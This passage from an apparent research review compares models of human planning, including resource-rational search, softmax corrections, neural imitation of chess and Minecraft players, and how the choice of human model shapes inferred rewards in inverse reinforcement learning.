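| 3, web with free clicking | Start, anywhere or end (three versions) | Optimal, with a forward bias | Over 509 in each |
| 4, cities | Anywhere | Optimal, with a forward bias | 295 |

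The optimal model was best in seven of the eight environments and clearly worse in the other. Some of its advantage may come from a better stopping rule rather than from better choices of what to examine. When Callaway and colleagues gave the heuristic models stopping rules that used the full range of possible rewards instead of only the average, those models improved considerably and were best in two of the eight environments.

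The change in search order is stronger evidence for the theory than the overall fit. The cost of a click alone would not make people search depth-first in one environment and breadth-first in another. A model with a fixed planning depth would not predict the change either, because its depth would stay the same when the large rewards move to the end. People also appeared to plan further when necessary in the gem puzzles of Eluchans and colleagues, who did not derive the depth from a cost of planning.

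The review *Naturalistic reinforcement learning* takes the match between people and the optimal model as a sign that human planning has developed to maximise efficiency. This conclusion goes beyond the experiments, which show that people can adapt their planning to a small task after instructions, practice rounds and immediate feedback, but not whether they would do so without that help.

### A preference for searching forward in time

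When participants could click anywhere, they still tended to examine locations in the order in which they would visit them. In the version with the same range of rewards everywhere, starting with the first location on a route is as good as starting with the second under the optimal model, because both are equally informative about the best route, but participants strongly preferred to start with the first. Of all their clicks in that version, 92.4% were on a location whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model.

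Participants lost little by preferring to search forward, since a planner that only searched forward would have earned nearly as much. They also searched in other orders when the incentive was strong enough. When the largest rewards were at the end of the web, participants most often clicked on a final location first and worked backwards. In the city task, they looked up a city out of order only 7.2% of the time, but were more likely to do so when it was more useful.

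Callaway and colleagues added a forward-bias parameter to all the models, which improved their predictions considerably. In the city task, the optimal model predicted best only with this bias. Without the bias, breadth-first search predicted best, because it moves forward by default.

The paper offers two explanations for the preference. In everyday life people often don't know which situations they could end up in, and can find out only by imagining one step after another. It may also be easier to simulate what an action leads to than to work out which action could have led to a given result. On either account, some computations take more effort than others, but the model assigns the same effort to all of them.

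### Limits of the experiments

Revealing rewards by clicking may change how people plan. The screen displays the rewards a participant has found, so she doesn't have to remember them, and the three-second wait replaces some of the mental effort. Someone planning in her head might search less, or lose track of a route and examine it again.

*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes another task, in which more of the planning happens in the participant's head. People had 15 seconds to find and follow a path through a branching diagram, and each click was a move. An artificial agent trained by reinforcement learning developed planning strategies like theirs, which suggests that similar methods could be useful when clicks do not reveal each step of planning.

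The environments were also small and deterministic. In a deterministic task, it is best to finish planning before the first move, and Callaway and colleagues required this in the main experiments. When a follow-up experiment removed the requirement, participants mixed planning with moving in only 3.9% of rounds. If actions had uncertain outcomes, it could be better to take a step, see what happened and then plan further, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' replanning agent does.

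The main gap is that the experiments do not include a comparison with per-action softmax. They score only predictions of clicks and decisions to stop, and per-action softmax predicts neither. To predict moves without seeing the clicks, an observer would have to average over the many ways the person might have planned.

### How people discover a planning strategy

Taken literally, the theory implies that people solve a hard problem to save effort on an easy one. The spider's route involves 17 locations, but the problem of choosing clicks has over four billion possible states, and the model ignores the effort of working out which click is best. Choosing clicks with the myopic model would take less computation, but that model earned less and predicted people poorly. A more plausible account is that people learn good strategies from experience with many similar problems.

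*Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (He and Lieder, 2025) examines how this learning might work, using data from an earlier experiment in which one unusual strategy, unknown to participants beforehand, suited every problem. The share of participants' planning that followed this strategy rose from under 1% on the first problem to 29% after 120 problems.

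Their basic model learns by trial and error. It represents a strategy as weights on 63 features, which determine how attractive each click is, and a softmax turns these values into probabilities. After each problem, the model adjusts the weights to make clicks more likely if they led to a good result after subtracting their cost. When He and Lieder fitted this model to participants' data in earlier work, it discovered the new strategy more slowly than the participants did.

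To close the gap, they tried three additions, separately and in every combination, which made eight variants including the plain model:

- **A reward for useful information.** The learner gets credit as soon as a click improves her plan. For example, if she intended to go left, finds −5 there and switches to a route with an expected reward of 0, the click earns 5.
- **A personal value of effort.** Each participant may find planning more or less unpleasant than the standard cost implies.
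- **Deliberation about stopping.** The learner calculates what she would earn by acting on her current plan, instead of learning the value of stopping from experience.

For about 70% of participants, the best-fitting model included at least one addition. Those whose best model included the personal value of effort averaged 1.87 clicks per problem, close to the optimal strategy's 1.67, and scored higher than the rest. The few whose best model included deliberation about stopping averaged only 0.43 clicks and scored lower. But He and Lieder used the same clicks to form these groups, so the differences do not show that the additions caused better or worse planning.

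None of the variants matched people's rate of discovery significantly better than the plain model. All still learned too slowly, even for the participants they fitted best. The additions helped describe individual differences in clicking, but all eight models lack something that speeds up human discovery.

The results also suggest that an optimal planner will predict people well only in some tasks. In the experiments of Callaway and colleagues, the best strategies resembled familiar kinds of search, and participants used them within 25 rounds. Where the best strategy was unfamiliar, most planning still didn't follow it after 120 problems. In that case, a model that assumed the optimal strategy from the start would have been wrong about most of what people did.

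### Coarse beliefs in repeated choices

People may also save effort by simplifying their beliefs before they plan. In *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice*, Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan (2026) asked 305 people to choose among three fictional airlines for ten flights on each of ten routes. Participants saw only whether each flight they chose was on time. An airline's punctuality varied between routes, but some airlines were better on average, so experience on earlier routes was useful on later ones.

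The researchers compared three kinds of planner. One starts afresh on every route. Another learns which airlines tend to be punctual and takes all its remaining uncertainty into account when it plans. The third learns in the same way but plans with a small random sample of the possibilities. For example, suppose this third planner uses a sample of one and is 60% confident that the first airline is usually best and 40% confident that the second is. It will act on the first belief for 60% of routes and on the second for the rest.

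The planner with a sample of one predicted choices best in all four conditions. In the condition with the clearest differences between airlines, its log-likelihood was −5,718, compared with −6,062 for the planner that started afresh and −6,208 for the planner that made full use of the uncertainty. There were 7,600 choices, which means it typically gave the actual choice about 7% more probability than the full planner did. The fit worsened as the sample size increased.

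This supports limited use of beliefs rather than limited planning depth, because all three planners looked ahead over the whole route. The planner with a sample of one also came first when the researchers cut the horizon to two or five flights, but they did not rank the short horizons against the full one. They also did not derive the sample size from how much effort thinking takes.

The advantage may also arise because the planner keeps its sampled belief for all ten flights on a route, so one draw governs many choices, as with policy-level noise. In the other two models, each departure from the best choice is independent. A fully rational planner with a lasting personal bias towards one airline might also have predicted better than these two, but the study does not include one.

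### Whether softmax already includes the cost of thinking

Softmax can also be considered resource-rational, since Ortega and Braun derived it from an information cost. If β represents the energy a person can use to find out which actions are good, as Cundy and Filan explain, it seems unnecessary to model the choice of computations as a separate problem.

But that cost covers only departures from a default, not the work of finding out which choice is best. Suppose the two routes in the example have rewards of +5 and +10. If the woman can see both rewards, she can take the +10. If they are hidden and each look costs 2 points, she looks at one and takes it, so she makes the worse choice half the time. The rewards and the default are the same in both cases, so softmax with a fixed β predicts the same error rate.

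Fitting a separate β to the hidden rewards does not solve the problem. An error rate of 50% implies a β of zero, so softmax would predict an error half the time even when the hidden rewards are +5 and −5. But in that case she always chooses correctly, because seeing either reward is enough for her to choose the +5.

Softmax remains a reasonable approximation when people can evaluate all their options about equally easily. It could also represent harder decisions if a modeller let β or the default vary with the situation. The modeller would then need an account of which situations are hard, which the metalevel problem is meant to provide.

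### Whether a free choice of costs can fit anything

A more general worry is that almost any behaviour is optimal for some set of costs. If a participant starts by clicking on an uninformative location, a modeller can assign no cost to that click and a high cost to every other click. The theory would then describe what she did without predicting anything.

Callaway and colleagues avoid most of this freedom by giving each participant a single cost that applies to every click. The forward bias restores some of it, because it is an extra parameter for a pattern that the single cost did not explain. The study by He and Lieder shows that flexible costs cannot fit everything. Their models let the value of effort differ from person to person but still learned too slowly. Adjusting the costs does much less to improve a model's fit when the rest of the model is fixed.

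A stricter test would estimate a person's cost in one task and use it to predict her planning in another. In the two-route example, someone who always looks exactly once must have a cost between 1.25 and 3.75 points. If all the rewards are ten times larger, she should look a second time whenever the first reward is +50 or −50. If they are ten times smaller, she should not look at all. A planner with a fixed budget of one look would look once in all three tasks. The experiments with different environments come close to this test, but each participant saw only one environment, and the researchers fitted her cost within it.

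Researchers could also change the cost directly by varying the wait after each click from one second to six. The fitted cost should rise steadily with the wait. Extending the line back to a wait of zero would give an estimate of the cost of mental effort alone, which they could use to predict how much the same people planned when there was no delay. If the fitted costs changed irregularly with the wait, or failed to predict planning without a delay, that would be evidence against the theory, even if the theory could still fit each set of clicks separately.

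## Comparison with models trained on human data and with simpler corrections to softmax

Planners with a depth limit, a search budget or a penalty on thinking need more computation than per-action softmax and require the modeller to specify more about the person. Two other approaches might predict people just as well. One adds a few parameters to softmax to correct its known failures. The other trains a neural network on so much recorded behaviour that it needs no theory of planning.

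### Three corrections to softmax

The smallest change gives each state its own inverse temperature:

P(a | s) = exp(β(s) Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β(s) Q*(s, a′)).

With two actions, this model can match any error rate up to 50% in each state, but it still predicts poorly for the commuter who keeps taking the longer route A. Even if β(s) is zero where the routes divide, the probability of taking A four mornings in a row is only 6%, and the predicted probability of A on the fifth morning is still 50%.

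*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* applies the idea to whole trajectories, whose probability is proportional to exp(Σ β(s) r(s)), where r(s) is the reward in state s. Only the product of β(s) and r(s) affects behaviour, so a β of 4 with a reward of 1 gives the same behaviour as a β of 1 with a reward of 4. To separate the two, the paper proposes pooling data from several people who want the same thing but are careless in different states. If they are all careless in the same state, that could still be mistaken for a low reward there.

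A second correction adds a tendency to repeat the last action. In the version that Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) use in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, a bonus b goes into the choice rule:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a) + b R(a)),

where R(a) is 1 for the action taken last time and 0 for all others. Because the bonus is not part of the reward, the model doesn't imply that the person enjoys repetition. Suppose that route B is worth 1 more than A, β = 2 and b = 3. The commuter takes A on the first morning with a probability of 12%, as before, but after a morning on A the probability rises to 73%. Four mornings in a row on A now have a probability of 4.7%, compared with 0.02% under ordinary softmax.

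This memory goes back only one step. If the commuter takes A four times and then B once, the predicted probability of A falls to 0.7%. The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) with α = 0.2 gives A 72%, because its prediction is based on all five mornings. The bonus also makes A rarer in the long run, at about 2% of mornings, because it strengthens the habit of taking B as well as the habit of taking A.

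The third correction allows for lapses, in which the person picks any of the n available actions with equal probability:

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) × softmax probability + ε/n.

If A is worth 20 less than B and β = 2, softmax gives A a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A lapse rate ε of 2% raises this to 1%, which can greatly reduce cross-entropy. In the road-crossing game of Kim and colleagues, which had five actions, the standard adversarial method had a cross-entropy of 15.67. A lapse rate of 5% would have given every action a probability of at least 1% and kept the cross-entropy at or below 4.6.

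The table shows which patterns each model can produce, with the BPD and a one-step planner for comparison.

| Pattern | β for each state | Repetition bonus | Lapses | BPD | One-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless in some places and careful in others | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, where losses come later |
| The same worse choice many times running | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if it looks better at first |
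| The same mistake again after one correct choice | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it looks better at first |
| A worse option preferred at the first encounter | No | No | No | No | Yes, if it looks better at first |
| A very costly slip now and then | Only if cheaper slips are common there too | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the cost comes later |

Abels and colleagues combine the repetition bonus and lapses with a mixture of full and one-step planning:

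P(a | s) = (1 − ε) [(1 − ω) p_full(a | s) + ω p_one(a | s)] + ε/n.

Here p_full and p_one are the probabilities given by applying the softmax rule with the repetition bonus to the values from full and one-step planning, and ω is the share of decisions made with one-step planning. Without lapses and the repetition bonus, this is the latent inference budget model with two possible budgets.

They fitted this rule to the choices of three language models in games about shared resources, so the results are not evidence about people. The full rule predicted held-out choices better than four restricted versions did. But each restricted version either fixed the player's preferences in advance or made its choices almost deterministic. None fitted the preferences together with an ordinary β, so the comparison doesn't show how much repetition, lapses and one-step planning add to a well-fitted softmax.

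### How predictable people are

When a person makes a move to which a model assigned a low probability, the model may be missing something, or the move may have been unpredictable. A large neural network can help distinguish these explanations. Researchers train it on recorded behaviour and make it larger until its predictions on new data stop improving. Its final score estimates the best performance any model could achieve with the same information.

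In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) compared a neural network trained on human games with the planning model, which combines a heuristic value with best-first search. They used the version of four-in-a-row that van Opheusden and colleagues had studied, with data from a phone app on which 1.2 million people had played 10.9 million games against a computer. They trained 25 networks of different sizes on 90% of the games and used the largest for the comparison.

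| Model | Cross-entropy per move | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | 2.17 | 34.9% |
| Largest network | 1.87 | 41.7% |

The network typically gave the move the player made about 1.35 times the probability that the planning model did. This gap is substantial because researchers had already refined the planning model over many experiments.

To find out what the planning model lacked, Kuperwajs and colleagues looked for positions where its probabilities differed most from the network's. Comparing the model directly with people would have been less useful. It ranked a different move first in 2.7 million test positions, and many of these cases were simply human blunders or random moves. The comparison with the network suggested three changes:

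- **Opening moves in the corners.** Many users started in a corner, especially the upper left, although this has no strategic benefit. Adding a preference for corners improved the predictions slightly.
- **Blocking the opponent.** The planning model often let the opponent complete four in a row, which people did much less systematically. A blocking move might add nothing to the player's own patterns, so it got a low heuristic value and the search dropped it before examining what would happen next. Giving extra weight to immediate threats solved this.
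- **Patterns with no room to grow.** People sometimes extended or blocked rows that could no longer reach four. A feature for such rows brought no further improvement.

The first two changes reduced cross-entropy by 0.031, about a tenth of the gap, so most of what the network had learned about people remained unexplained. The most useful change also improved the heuristic without changing the search procedure, which again shows how closely the two depend on each other. A longer search would not have found the blocking moves if it had already discarded them.

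The network's score is a ceiling only for models that predict from the current board and treat all players alike. Suppose half of all players always open in the corner and the other half always open in the centre. Without information about who is playing, a network can do no better than assign a 50% probability to each opening, while a model that uses a player's earlier games could be right every time. The BPD relies on this kind of information, so it could in principle score higher than the network. The planning model also had to use one set of parameters for everyone, whereas earlier studies had fitted it to individual players.

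### Search that stays close to human play

Imitation and planning can also work together. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, start with a network trained to imitate people and let a search correct it. Write τ(a) for the probability that the network gives to action a, and Q(a) for the value that the search finds. The player makes the same trade-off as in Ortega and Braun's derivation of softmax, with human behaviour as the default and 1/λ in place of β:

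π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

A higher λ keeps the player closer to τ. Suppose τ, learned by imitation, gives move A 70% and move B 30%, and the search estimates B's value as 0.1 higher than A's. B then gets 54% when λ = 0.1 and 32% when λ = 1. With a uniform τ and several players, the method leads to a quantal response equilibrium.

The chess and Go experiments used ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, which approximates a closely related trade-off. A constant c controls how closely the search follows the imitation network. For chess, that network came from Maia, a family of networks that predict the moves of online players at particular ratings. The table gives top-1 accuracy, with a standard error of about 0.1 points.

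| Players | Imitation alone | Best setting of c | Lowest c tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A little search improved predictions, more so for stronger players, but relying on it too much made them worse. Earlier work on Maia had concluded that search harmed predictions, but it had used the settings of a standard chess engine, and the choice of one constant was enough to reverse the result.

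In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which everyone moves at once, adding search did not clearly improve predictions of people's moves. With the right λ, the player that used search was about as accurate as imitation alone and scored 1.4 times as much. Search without any pull towards human play was much worse at predicting people's moves.

These accuracies are now mainly of historical interest. Maia-3, released in 2026, ranks the move actually played as most likely about 62% of the time for players rated 2500 to 2800. The comparison is only rough because the players and the excluded moves differ.

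### Recent chess models

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a network that learns from human games to predict the next move, the player's thinking time and the result. Allie searches each position in proportion to the predicted thinking time. According to the paper, this lets it match the strength of human players almost perfectly up to grandmaster level. Matching strength is an easier test than predicting moves, because two equally strong players can make different mistakes.

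Carlson (2026) tests prediction directly with *Matilda*, a system in which the chess engine Stockfish evaluates the 16 most likely moves from the imitation network Maia-3. A small network then adjusts each move's probability using both Maia-3's output and Stockfish's evaluations. In blitz games, where each player has only a few minutes, the adjustment raised top-1 accuracy for players rated above 3000 from 60.1% to 66.1% and reduced cross-entropy by 18.5%.

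Extra training data might explain some of this gain, so Carlson trained pairs of smaller models that were identical except that only one received the engine's evaluations. The evaluations lowered cross-entropy by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% for those above 3000. Without the evaluations, the extra training improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%.

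The gains were under 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800, but we can infer little from this about how those players think, because Carlson ran the engine only on their rapid games, a slower format that made up a small share of the data. Carlson did not run it at all for players rated below 2500. Jacob, Wu and colleagues found gains at much lower ratings, which suggests that search carries some information there too. In a parallel test in Go that included weaker players, the search evaluations made practically no difference for strong amateurs but lowered cross-entropy by about 2% for professionals.

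Carlson interprets the results as evidence that experts check a few candidate moves by calculation. The gain was largest, at 41%, where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. But Stockfish searches far deeper than a person does, and its depth setting is the same for every player. The experiment shows that Stockfish's results help predict which moves experts choose, but it can't show how far the experts looked ahead or whether they recognised the flaw without calculating.

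Undetected cheating could also make an engine look like a good model of people. Between 76% and 98% of the original data above 3000 came from bots or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. Carlson removed these accounts, but some cheaters may have escaped detection. Cheating is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the gain also appeared in professional Go games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go engines were available.

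The same study provides some evidence about lasting individual habits. Carlson gave each player a list of 32 numbers, learned from their past games, which lowered cross-entropy by a further 0.4% overall and by 1.4% for players rated 1000 to 1250. For a new player, the list began to help after about 60 moves. These gains are small, perhaps because chess positions rarely recur, so players have few chances to repeat exactly the same mistake.

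### Builders in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero*, which studies assistants that help people build houses in Minecraft, also tested how well its eight models of the human builder predicted real builders. It used 18 building sessions by five people, and half of the sessions included a human assistant. *AssistanceZero* reports cross-entropy and how much of the house each model completed when building alone. The table leaves out the imitation models trained on only half of the data.

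| Model of the builder | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, with assistant | Built in 3 minutes | Built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with an entropy bonus, approximating softmax | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% |
| AlphaZero, trained by search and self-play | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% |
| Cloning with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% |
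| People | – | – | 25% | 80% |

Behaviour cloning predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built much too slowly. Adding search made its predictions slightly worse but brought its pace close to that of people. A model that better predicts the next action can therefore still be worse at simulating a whole session.

The softmax model's score of 12.23 is too poor to be very informative. The game has just over 20,000 possible actions, most of them unavailable at any given moment, and a model that gave them all the same probability would score about 10, which is better. The softmax model must have given almost no probability to many of the actions people took. It also built three times as much as people did in the first three minutes, which suggests that it was far too close to optimal. A lower β and a lapse rate would have reduced both problems, though it is unclear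 by how much.

The researchers also found that a cloning model with access to the builder's earlier actions predicted better than one that saw only the current state. They suggest that the earlier actions let the model recognise different levels of skill. This supports the BPD's assumption that past actions carry extra information about a person, but it does not show that people's policies follow the distribution the BPD proposes.

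### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would start with a softmax model whose β is fitted to human data, unlike the one in Laidlaw and Dragan's Overcooked experiments. Fitting β takes little data because it is a single number. A study that allows no human data should at least report results for every model over a range of β.

The data for fitting and testing should come from different people and different tasks, because a flexible model can otherwise succeed by remembering individuals or positions. Carlson kept 10% of players out of training and tested the rest only on their later games. Even so, 23% of the test moves above 3000 repeated a move that the same player had made in the same position in the training data. Removing these moves changed the reduction in cross-entropy for blitz and rapid games combined only from 21.9% to 20.9%, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

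The models should also have similar flexibility and information. If the planner's depth is fitted to each person, the softmax model's β should be too. If the BPD conditions on the whole history, the model it is compared with should at least have a repetition bonus. Carlson's paired models isolated search well because they differed only in whether they received the engine's evaluations. A study of planning depth could do the same by keeping the heuristic and refitting β with the search switched off.

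Idle actions need a score of their own. For any action a other than waiting, the loss splits exactly into two parts:

−log P(a) = −log P(not waiting) − log P(a | not waiting).

The first part measures how well a model predicts when people act, and the second measures how well it predicts what they do. In Overcooked, where most recorded actions were "stay", the total mostly reflects timing. Giving every model the same fitted probability of waiting would prevent good predictions of timing from hiding poor predictions of choices.

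The most important test is a new environment. A planning model can recalculate its values when the rules change, while a network trained on the old rules may have no relevant data. But a softmax model can recalculate its values too, so a bounded-planning model that beats behaviour cloning in a new environment would not by itself show that people's planning is bounded. A fair comparison would also give cloning a way to handle new rules, for example by training the network on many sets of rules and including the current ones in its input. Networks retain some human tendencies in unfamiliar situations. When *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) placed Maia in a team, which could lead it into unusual positions, it kept a human-like preference for captures and checks, though it showed no reluctance to move pieces backwards.

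Abels and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with language models by fitting their combined rule in one game and using it in another without refitting. The rule usually matched or exceeded the accuracy of an optimal planner given the preferences each language model had been told to have. The planner's choices were again nearly deterministic, so the comparison still lacks a softmax model with a fitted β.

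A small example shows how the missing test could distinguish these models. Suppose L gives +5 now and +10 at the next step, R gives +2 now and nothing later, and people choose L 95% of the time. A one-step planner with a heuristic value of zero fits this rate with β = 1, and softmax on the full values fits it equally well with β = 0.23. The experimenter then changes L's immediate reward to −1 and tells the participants. With the same values of β, the one-step planner now predicts that they choose R 95% of the time, while softmax predicts 17%. A clone trained only on the old choices still predicts 5%.

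## What the choice of human model does to inferred rewards

Two models can fit a person's past choices equally well but imply different rewards. An assistant that acts on the inferred reward will then serve her well or badly depending on which model it uses.

### A payoff the person may never have considered

A woman takes a sure reward of +2 instead of a path that gives −1 and then x. An observer sees her choice but doesn't know x. Under per-action softmax with β = 1, she takes the sure reward 95% of the time if x = 0 and 0.09% of the time if x = 10, so her choice is strong evidence that x is small. If she is instead a one-step planner with a heuristic value of zero, she never considers x and takes the sure reward 95% of the time in both cases, so her choice gives no information about x.

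Suppose the observer initially thinks x is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The table shows the probability of x = 10 after the woman takes the sure reward once, and after she takes it ten times in a row.

| The observer's model of her | After one choice | After ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.1% | Practically 0% |
| Softmax, β = 0.1 | 37% | 0.4% |
| Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD), α = 0.2, β = 1 | 4% | 0.2% |
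| One-step planner, β = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Even odds between softmax and the one-step planner, both with β = 1 | 33% | 33% |

Lowering β makes inferences from the softmax model less certain at first, but each repeated choice still counts as new evidence, so they soon become confident again. The BPD assumes that people have habits, so repetition changes its inferences less. Its results still end up close to softmax's because the probability it assigns to each policy depends on that policy's true return. If x = 10, always taking the sure reward loses 7 points each time, so the BPD gives that habit a low probability from the start.

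In the last row, the observer doesn't know which kind of planner the woman is. Seeing more of her choices doesn't help, because a one-step planner and a full planner who knows that x is 0 would both keep taking the sure reward.

An assistant that has to choose for her would act differently depending on which model it assumed. If it assumes softmax with β = 1, it takes the +2, which gives up 7 points if x is really 10. If it assumes a one-step planner, it values the path at 4, the average of −1 and 9, and takes it.

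### People who give in to temptation

Discounting can mislead an observer in a similar way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who discount hyperbolically, multiplying a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). Such people can change their minds as a reward gets closer.

For example, let k = 1, and suppose that a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. A woman starts five steps from the doughnut shop, and the café is two steps further along the same road. She values the doughnut at 6/6 = 1 and the meal at 10/8 = 1.25, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, she values the doughnut at 6 and the meal at only 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes in.

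A "naive" planner doesn't foresee this change of mind, but a "sophisticated" planner does and may take a longer route that avoids the shop. If the detour takes eight steps, she values the meal at 10/9, or about 1.1, which is still more than she values the doughnut. Both planners choose by softmax over their discounted values, but they make different assumptions about their own later choices.

Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. In one of their examples, a person walks past the most direct route to a doughnut shop, heads for a café and ends up in a second doughnut shop. If she knows the area and the two shops are equally good, either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive planner. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts to have set off for it, but not so much more that she could resist the second shop.

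Two experiments then compared the model's explanations with those of human observers. In the first, 120 people who had already seen the walker go to the café twice rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her later route. In the second, people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. The model's three most plausible explanations were also the participants' top three, and both rankings put false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency.

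In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. 54% concluded that she preferred the café, and the model gave this conclusion a probability of 59%. A model without time inconsistency favoured the doughnut shop. With 50 people, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the result doesn't establish that a majority would favour the café, but it suggests that many people look beyond the option chosen most often. Evans and colleagues call for ways to evaluate such models that don't rely on observers' judgments.

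*Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), an earlier workshop paper from the same line of work, covered short-sighted planning as well as hyperbolic discounting. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), both papers showed that repeated mistakes mislead an observer who assumes mistakes are random noise.

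### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Evans and colleagues limited the possible kinds of planner in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without such limits. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and assume the observer knows the person's whole policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner returns that policy when given that reward, because one possible planner returns that policy for every reward.

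Three pairs of planner and reward fit any behaviour at all:

- The planner ignores the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner maximises the immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for every other action.
- The planner minimises the immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for each action the person takes and 0 for every other action.

The second planner has depth 1 and a heuristic value of zero, so a very short planning depth can explain any behaviour if the reward is free to vary. The heuristic value adds another ambiguity. If the woman plans one step ahead, her choice of the sure reward suggests only that she expects less than 3 from the end of the costly path, and that expectation may have little to do with x.

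Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to find the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any correct description contains enough information to calculate the person's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three pairs above, so all three are about as short as the shortest correct description. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who pursues her goals from one who consistently works against the opposite goals.

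The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the proof needs a language in which these few steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann give only an informal argument that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the three pairs. But the ambiguity about sign doesn't depend on that argument. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people probably want or how rational they are, which behaviour alone can't supply.

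Even a correct model of planning may leave the reward uncertain. An observer who knows that the woman plans one step ahead still can't work out x from her choice of the sure +2. Similarly, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people discount hyperbolically, or in any other non-exponential way, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to work out which policy would be best for them.

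### Data that separate planning from preferences

More data can help if the observer assumes that a person plans in much the same way across similar tasks and considers only certain kinds of planner. It helps to vary how far ahead the important rewards lie. If the woman chooses between immediate rewards of x and 2, she behaves the same way whether she is a one-step planner or a full planner. With β = 1, she chooses x 99.97% of the time if x = 10 and 12% of the time if x = 0. Seeing her choose x once raises the probability that x = 10 from 50% to 89%.

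Tasks with known rewards can reveal how she plans. Suppose the observer first gives her the same choice between a sure +2 and a costly path, but this time both know the later payoff is 10. Before this test, she is equally likely to plan one step ahead or two. If she takes the sure reward, she is almost certainly a one-step planner, and taking it again when the observer doesn't know x leaves the probability that x = 10 at 50%. If she takes the path in the test and the sure reward afterwards, that probability falls to 4%.

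Comparing complete outcomes can also help, because it removes much of the need to plan. If the observer shows the woman "lose 1, then gain x" next to "gain 2", she can compare the totals without discovering the later payoff herself. She may still judge them badly, for example by giving too much weight to the immediate loss.

Response times might help too. If someone takes the sure reward at once, she probably hasn't looked far down the other path, but she may also choose quickly because she already knows that x is small. There is little evidence that response times improve reward inference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* mentions earlier work that used clicks and time spent to adjust β, but that work did not test whether the adjustment reduced the effect of cognitive biases.

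### Learning the planner

With enough tasks, an observer could try to learn the planner instead of choosing one in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated people in mazes. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure resembles the step-by-step calculation of values, to predict a policy from a maze and a reward. Because small changes in the reward measurably change the predictions, the method can also work backwards, adjusting the reward until the predictions match the observed behaviour.

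Two ways around the identifiability problem were tried. In the first, a neural network learned how a person plans from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the second, no rewards were known. The network first learned to imitate an optimal planner, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. The second method assumes that people are fairly close to optimal.

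The table shows how much an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The average covers twelve kinds of simulated people, half of them with softmax noise.

| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes softmax | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
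| Average | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Short-sighted, noisy | 77.7% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| Naive discounter | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Naive discounter, noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues consider this benefit small compared with the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural network. For an optimal person, the exact planner achieved 98.1% of the maximum, while the network that had learned from known rewards achieved 86.9%.

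Their conclusion fits the people without noise, including the biased ones, but not the averages, where both learned planners did better than the exact one. The exact planner failed badly for some noisy people, scoring 8.7% for someone who simply followed softmax. Shah and colleagues don't report results for an exact softmax planner with β fitted to each person, which might have avoided these failures with little extra effort.

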